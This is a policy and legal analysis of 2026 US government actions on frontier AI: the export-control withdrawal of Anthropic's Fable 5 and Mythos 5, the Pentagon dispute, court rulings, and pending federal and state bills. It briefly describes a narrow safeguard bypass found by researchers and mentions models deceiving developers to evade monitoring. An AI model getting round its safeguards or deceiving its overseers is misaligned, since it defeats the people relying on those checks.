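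Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before release to the public. The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with those partners and gives no criteria for choosing them. In theory, the government and a developer could agree never to release a model more widely.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

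On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

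On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which said talks had "yielded significant progress". Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments.

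OpenAI received no such order. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a general release on 8 July. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework the executive order called for, but did not publish it. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about it.

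### The security case and Anthropic's reply

The government had a serious reason to worry. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards. If someone found a reliable way around those safeguards, instructions can spread online within hours, and hundreds of millions of users might gain that ability.

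Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past some of the safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, the company refused, and the government used export controls reluctantly, as a last resort. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (Atlantic Council, 2026) reports that a White House official told Politico the controls came "after begging them for hours to work with us".

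Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. No tester had found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities, even though the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

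Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It added that researchers at the government's own AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

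Anthropic's evidence is more detailed than the government's, but Anthropic wanted its product back. The government may have had secret information about how an adversary could use the bypass, but it published no technical assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped a real danger or overreacted to a minor one. Rozenshtein adds that officials reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. That weakens the case that the model's abilities alone explain the controls, though it does not prove that anyone acted out of spite.

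### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's export bureau uses to tell one company, privately, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule. Those letters usually concerned particular customers, while Lutnick's covered nearly all non-Americans.

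The export control reached people inside the United States through the idea of a "deemed export". If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the regulations treat this as an export to India. Permanent residents do not count as foreign under this rule. The rule applies easily to Anthropic employees who handle a model's weights, since the weights are the technology itself.

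A customer who types a question into Fable 5 does not receive the model's weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, finds little support for treating the answer as an export of the model. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country.

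The government could also argue that access to a model may give away some of the technology, because users can ask it enormous numbers of questions and train a rival on the answers. Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers could qualify as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. He calls the legal authority plausible, but notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that existing law does not already cover such access.

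### Which checks operated

No company could look up the standard it had to meet, because the threshold in the executive order was classified and Commerce announced no test for imposing or lifting the controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the administration did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with a broad release. Tillipman accepts that officials must keep the test questions secret, because developers would otherwise train their models to pass. But officials could tell developers what kinds of ability trigger a review without revealing the questions.

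The reasons for the order came out late and in pieces. The letter cited legal provisions but gave no facts. Sacks, by then a former official, offered an explanation in public. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the export bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the AI testing centre elsewhere in the department, according to S&P Global (2026). In an ordinary APA case, a court would judge the order on the reasons officials gave when they issued it, and the letter gave hardly any.

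Anthropic had no formal hearing, but it could answer the government's concerns in private talks for two and a half weeks after the order and, if the White House account is right, before it as well. Negotiation can be quicker than a hearing and may have produced a better filter. However, it leaves no ruling that the next company can rely on, and the government can ask for things unrelated to the original problem. For example, Anthropic promised to cooperate on future models, which went well beyond fixing one bypass.

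An internal check was also missing. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review a company's application for an export licence. Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter needs no such review, and that this one had none. Imposing the restriction therefore required less review than granting a company an exception to it might have.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of going to court. No judge has therefore decided whether access to a model is an export, and the department can use the same theory again.

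Congress asked good questions but did not change the outcome. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations and the criteria for restoring access, and asked whether the department had followed the notice process that the 2018 law sets out for emerging technologies. At the July hearing, after the controls had ended, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that major policies now arrive in private letters to individual companies.

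Publicity was the most effective check. "Is informed" letters are normally secret, but Anthropic disclosed this one within hours, and Bloomberg published the text four days later. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the shutdown. All this depended on the order affecting a famous product that millions of people were using. If Commerce sends a similar letter about an unannounced model, only the company and a few officials may ever know about it.

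### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had fought the same administration in court. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal weapons that operate without human control. On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.

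On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a "supply chain risk" under a law that lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems to guard against sabotage by an adversary. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and a federal judge in California blocked all three measures on 26 March.

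The government worried that the military would depend on a system it could not see inside, from a company that disapproved of some of the military's work. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation. He also said the company had expected the Pentagon to call for permission before making an exception to the company's limits, which no commander would want to do during a battle.

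The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo written after the announcements of 27 February. The government had claimed that Anthropic could reach a model once the Pentagon was running it, but nothing in the record showed how, and the government eventually backed away from the claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect. The day after the formal designation, Michael had written "I think we are very close here" in an email to Anthropic about their draft contract.

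The court found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a hearing that the Constitution requires. Applying the test from the 1983 airbag case, *State Farm*, it also held the designation arbitrary. Officials had not explained, as the statute requires, why milder measures would not work. The court left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another supplier and rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. At the time of the ruling, the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold until the federal appeals court in Washington decided a related case.

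### Whether the precedents failed

Long-standing administrative law worked well in the supply-chain case. The judge examined the record, looked for the reasons officials gave at the time, and blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. She could see that the memo offered little justification without understanding how a language model works. This is strong evidence that such legal checks can carry over to AI.

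The checks did much less in June, chiefly because officials used a law that excludes them. The two disputes differ in other ways too. The export controls lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic may have preferred a quick deal to a lawsuit even under a statute that made suing easier. But a lawsuit would have been harder to win without the APA, because Anthropic would have had to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and a letter with no reasons gives a judge little evidence of an improper motive.

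Free speech offers one way around the exemption. EFF, a digital rights group, compares the order to the export controls on encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a licence to publish an encryption program and sued. A federal trial court agreed that software can be protected speech. An appeals panel agreed in part in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules. Mark and Scher note that the case binds no court today. They also expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights, so this argument may fail for the weights, which pose the greatest danger.

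Congress wrote the exemption for military and foreign affairs into the APA in 1946, and in later laws it kept export decisions outside most of the act. These exemptions are as much a part of the regulatory precedent as notice and comment is. A frontier model can be a consumer product, a military tool and an export at once, so officials can often choose the law with the fewest checks. Unlike the good cause exception, the export exemption does not require an agency to explain why it skipped public comment.

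The GPT-5.6 case is harder still, because there was no order to review. OpenAI agreed to a request two weeks after its rival lost two products. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress somebody's speech, so courts can review some informal threats. But a company has to be willing to sue, and one that needs the government's goodwill for its next release will usually keep quiet.

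Tillipman expects federal purchasing to add to the pressure. Agencies could prefer suppliers whose models have been through the government's tests, and later make the tests a condition of sale. Cloud security requirements followed this path. They began as White House guidance, became mandatory in practice, and were finally written into statute. The APA's notice and comment section also exempts contracts, although a separate law requires public comment on many purchasing rules.

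The Atomic Energy Commission regulated the industry it promoted, and the NSA could face a similar conflict. The NSA defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and the California court cited news reports that the agency had begun using Mythos. Its director now decides which models need special handling, and he could be tempted to restrict a powerful hacking model to a few partners because his agency finds it useful. Tillipman and the Atlantic Council would both give the leading role to the civilian testing centre. Under Tillipman's proposal, the NSA would only supply the centre with secret information about threats.

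Critics from different political camps dislike the present arrangement. The libertarian Cato Institute opposes an "FDA for AI" but argues that the informal system is worse than formal licensing, because a licensing agency would at least have to give public reasons and hear appeals. The left-leaning Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could secretly give one party early access to a powerful model before an election. Several bills in Congress would replace the arrangement.

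The Atlantic Council proposes that officials make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before shutting down a widely used model, send it to congressional committees within 48 hours, and let the order expire after 30 days unless they have new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the 18-day order, but the written finding would have given Legion's lawyers and the four House members something specific to challenge. Judges could read any secret parts in private. The Center for American Progress would apply disclosure and court review to any restriction on a model "regardless of the authority used". Officials could still act within hours under export law, but using that law would not let them avoid a judge.

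## Whether the old checks still exist to be copied

A judge hearing a challenge to an AI order today would apply different law than judges did for most of the past century. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has changed how far judges defer to agencies, how clearly Congress must grant them power, how they can impose fines and whom the president can dismiss. None of these rulings was about AI, but they determine which of the old checks Congress could still build into an AI regulator.

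### What changed

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) began when herring-fishing companies objected to paying up to about $700 a day for the observers that the government required on their boats. Lower courts had upheld the charge under *Chevron*, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, holding that the APA requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may give weight to the agency's view.

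A new law might require developers to test a model before "deployment" without saying whether that includes use by the developer's own staff. Under *Chevron*, an AI agency could have settled the question and changed its answer as the technology changed. Now courts would settle it, and those in different parts of the country might disagree until the Supreme Court ruled.

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, found that agencies won 77% of disputes where federal appeals courts applied *Chevron*, and 39% where judges decided the question afresh. The gap probably overstates the effect of deference, because judges may have applied *Chevron* more readily when they already agreed with the agency. Congress can also recover much of the lost flexibility through careful drafting. The Court accepted that a statute may expressly let an agency define a term or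 decide what is "reasonable", in which case the judge checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and explained its decision. Judges still defer to an agency's findings of fact, such as whether a test showed that a model could help someone make a weapon.

The major questions doctrine limits the powers an agency can find in an old or vague law. The EPA had tried to cut emissions by making the power industry shift from coal to cleaner sources. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a power of such economic and political importance needs clear authorisation from Congress. Justice Brewer had applied much the same rule to railroad rates in 1897. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could require approval for AI models.

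The Supreme Court can also hold presidents to the text of a statute. In February 2026 it ruled that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, though only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court reviewed a $300,000 fine that the Securities and Exchange Commission had imposed on George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager it accused of misleading investors. One of the agency's own judges had heard the case. The Court held that Jarkesy had a right to a jury, because the agency was seeking a money penalty for something very like fraud, which ordinary courts had tried for centuries. An AI developer accused of lying about its safety tests could make the same argument. A developer that had merely filed a report late would have a weaker case, since the Court left in place a 1977 decision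 that let officials fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety standards.

Jury trials would not greatly hamper a regulator that supervised five companies. They would constrain automated enforcement more, because no agency could bring 100,000 fraud cases if every defendant demanded a jury. But the Court made an exception for disputes over public benefits, so a federal version of Robodebt could still operate without juries. The ruling also concerns fines, so it would not entitle a developer to a jury before officials blocked its model.

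The largest change came on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed dismissal only for stated causes. The Court held 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president must control the commission because it "unquestionably exercises executive power" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the president can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will.

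The Federal Reserve's governors have so far kept their protection from dismissal. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that, on the same day as its ruling on other agencies, the Court voted 5–4 to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her case continues. In 2025 the Court had distinguished the Federal Reserve from other agencies by its unusual structure and its descent from the first national banks. An AI commission could hardly claim a similar structure or history. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license advanced AI models. Congress could still create such a body, but probably could not protect its members from dismissal.

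Career officials lost protection as well. Most federal employees can be dismissed only for a reason and after notice, and they can appeal. In February 2026, as Caputo notes, the government's personnel office issued a rule creating a class of career posts, called Schedule Policy/Career, whose holders have neither the usual dismissal procedures nor the right to appeal. An executive order put the rule into effect in June. The office expected it to cover about 50,000 people whose work influences policy.

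### Courts over agencies, presidents within them

These changes gave courts more power over agencies' actions and presidents more power over agency officials. The changes mostly help an AI developer that thinks a regulator has gone too far. The developer can ask a judge to interpret the statute independently, argue that Congress never clearly granted the power and, in some cases, demand a jury.

People who think a regulator has done too little gain much less from the courts. Since *Heckler v. Chaney*, courts have rarely reviewed decisions not to enforce the law. The old protection against dismissal was designed for cases such as a president telling a regulator to drop an investigation into a friendly company. Without it, the head of an AI regulator could be fired for refusing, and a more compliant successor could close the investigation without review by a judge.

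*Loper Bright* depends on the Administrative Procedure Act's instructions to judges, but actions under the export-control law used against Anthropic's models in June are exempt from that part of the act. This gives a president who wants to avoid stricter judicial review a reason to use export controls instead of a regulator that Congress designed.

Dismissals can cut off information too. Minority-party commissioners often publish dissents, from which outsiders can learn what the majority ignored. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, leaving no Democrat to write dissents.

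### Accountability and expertise

Roberts wrote that officials who use the president's power must be removable by the president, because otherwise they do not answer to the president and voters cannot hold the president responsible for what they do. (Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes the passage.) The argument has some force for frontier AI. If a regulator approved a model that then caused a disaster, five commissioners on staggered terms could blame one another, and the president could blame the commission. Under *Slaughter*, the president can remove the commissioners, so voters know who is responsible.

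Caputo thinks the Court's decisions share the aim of moving power to people the public can identify. Judges say what the law means, Congress makes the largest choices in plain words, juries decide some penalties, and the president answers for the rest. This reading also helps explain two cases from 2025 in which agencies won. In one, the Court told judges to interfere less with environmental reviews, which had become very long. In the other, it declined to revive the nondelegation doctrine. A Court that simply disliked agencies would have been less likely to rule for them in either case.

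In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the majority had turned the president's duty to execute the laws faithfully into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws". Caputo, whose objection is more practical, agrees that agencies had become hard to hold to account but thinks the Court is correcting this by making them less capable, just as advanced AI requires more expertise. He cites Nicholas Bednar's research, which finds a correlation between agencies' independence and their capability. That correlation doesn't show that independence makes agencies more capable, since Congress may give independence to the agencies it also funds well.

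The critics are right that something has been lost, but the agencies that most resemble an AI safety regulator were never independent of the president. Presidents could always dismiss the heads of the EPA and the FDA. Members of the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Atomic Energy Commission were protected from dismissal, but the Atomic Energy Commission still kept its safety advisers' doubts about a reactor from the public. Knowing whom to blame is also of limited use to voters who never learn what happened, as when officials decide in secret which models may go on sale.

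The change to the civil service may therefore matter more than *Slaughter*. Frances Kelsey, who held up thalidomide, was a newly hired FDA reviewer, not a political appointee. An AI agency would need people in similar jobs to tell a powerful company that its evidence was inadequate. It is unclear whether such reviewers would count as influencing policy, but their supervisors very likely would. A supervisor who fears dismissal may overrule a reviewer, as FAA managers did in Boeing's favour. Congress could remove the doubt by writing job protection for technical staff into the law that creates the agency. *Slaughter* was about agency heads, so protection for ordinary employees would have a better chance in court, though a president might contest it.

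### The three bills in Congress

Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three proposals. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the original version in July, with sponsors from both parties. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, from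 the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends in January, so all three will have to be introduced in the next one.

The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not cover appeals to court, reports to Congress or expiry dates, and the table marks those entries as unknown.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
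|---|---|---|---|
| Main power | Block dangerous models | Approve each advanced model before release | Block release, halt models in an emergency, limit the pace of development |
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Approval required; criteria unknown | Binding standards set by government |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
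| Review by courts | Unknown | Unknown | Sponsors promise due process; details unknown |
| Reports to Congress | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Insulation from politics | Little: regulator in the Commerce Department | Little: regulator in the Commerce Department | Little: regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Expiry | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time, so *Slaughter* removes nothing from these designs. But it does mean oversight has to rely more on the other checks.

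All three bills would at least satisfy the major questions doctrine better than older laws do, because they expressly grant the power to block models. The SAFE AI Act, the most explicit of the three, would let officials require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. If Congress passed the Act, a court could not easily say that Congress had never considered granting such powers.

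The revised FRONTIER Act has a different weakness, which is that it provides a power to block dangerous models without setting binding standards. Companies would have to guess what they must do, and judges would have little to measure an order against. The Supreme Court would probably not strike the law down for that reason, given its 2025 decision on delegation. But the Commerce Department's June order showed how hard it is to contest a restriction when nobody has announced the standard for imposing it.

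The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug regulation, since a company would need permission before release. Like the FRONTIER Act, it leaves testing to outside organisations, so it would have the same problems as private regulators. A president could also press the commerce secretary to favour lenient testers. The SAFE AI Act would avoid some of these problems by placing government evaluators in the companies, where they could see raw results instead of a summary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at reactors since the late 1970s and limits how long each can stay at one site, to keep them from growing too close to the staff. An AI agency with a few evaluators at each of five companies would need a similar rule.

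The timing of the SAFE AI Act is its most worrying feature. The secretary would get the power to halt models almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months, or about five doublings of METR's time horizon at the recent rate. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and quotes sponsors who describe the emergency power as targeted at serious and immediate danger. If the appeal procedure is among the delayed measures, officials would hold their strongest power for a year and a half before anyone could use the procedure against them. The drafters could fix this by starting both on the same day.

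The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Injured people could sue without waiting for an official to act, so liability is one of the few parts of these bills that a president could not disable by replacing the regulator's leaders.

### The states as a separate check

State officials do not work for the president, and states have moved faster than Congress on frontier AI. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) explains that state legislators turned from liability towards transparency after California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks and follow them.

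California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who reveal serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

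Published frameworks let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, but a company can make promises that are easy to keep. Audits can show whether the company kept its promises but may not show whether those promises were adequate. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on how to implement the California law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices to influence AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

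These laws restrain companies directly and federal officials only indirectly. If a federal agency ignored a dangerous incident to help a company, California might still have a report of it. Outsiders might not see that report, because the state exempts incident reports from its public records law. States can also sue federal agencies that do too little. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a group of states persuaded the Supreme Court that the EPA had wrongly refused to consider regulating greenhouse gases from cars. The recent federal decisions offer little help with this kind of suit.

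However, a state cannot lift a federal order against a model or read the secret evidence behind that order. State officials can also misuse power, and some want a great deal of it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A state that won such a case would in effect set policy for the other forty-nine.

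Developers object that they cannot follow fifty different laws, and the federal government has repeatedly tried to override (preempt) state laws. In 1886 the Supreme Court stopped states from regulating railroad traffic that crossed their borders, but it has since become more tolerant of state laws that affect business in other states. In 2023 it upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. The main threat to state AI laws now comes from Congress and the president.

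In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how a Senate committee tied the moratorium to federal broadband funds, so states could keep their laws only by giving up the money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

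Later proposals offered federal safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on one such proposal, a June draft from Obernolte and Trahan called the Great American AI Act. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft as written would do more harm than good. A state could lose protections through small differences in wording. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the state definitions in one way, because it did not require actual harm. But unlike the state laws, it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring.

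The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. By December, none of the three main bills would have overridden stronger state laws, and Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

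Keeping state rules alongside federal ones is better while the federal regulator is untested and answers to one person. If a president chose not to enforce a federal law, the Illinois audits might be the only compulsory ones. A single national standard would be cheaper for developers, and the case for one would be stronger if federal oversight had its own secure appeals and auditors. In the meantime, Congress could reduce the cost by letting developers send the same report to every government that requires one.

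### Checks without an independent agency

Several of the older checks never depended on protecting commissioners from dismissal. Federal judges hold office for life, and the APA still lets them demand evidence and reasons from agencies. The special court for wartime price controls consisted of judges from other federal courts. Congress could set up a court to review AI orders in the same way, and *Slaughter* would not give the president the power to dismiss its judges.

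Only Congress, not the president, can remove the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office. But this also means the office cannot give orders, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The office could still inspect an AI agency's files and publish what it found. Inspectors general, who work inside the agencies, have much less protection from the president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not give the inspectors general their jobs back.

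Congress will become a more active check in January, when Democrats take control with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Senator Ed Markey joked on election night about how many subpoenas they would issue. Committees can demand documents from Commerce officials and AI companies with a simple majority, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present. The new majority can therefore investigate the president's use of AI powers much more easily than it can limit them. This check weakens whenever the president's party controls Congress, as it did when Commerce restricted the two models in June.

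Public disclosure depends less on who holds office, if the law requires companies to publish directly instead of reporting to a department that may withhold the results. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in October, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Those audits could be useful, but a later president could drop the demand as easily as this one made it, whereas ending the Illinois audit requirement would take a vote of the state's legislature or an act of Congress.
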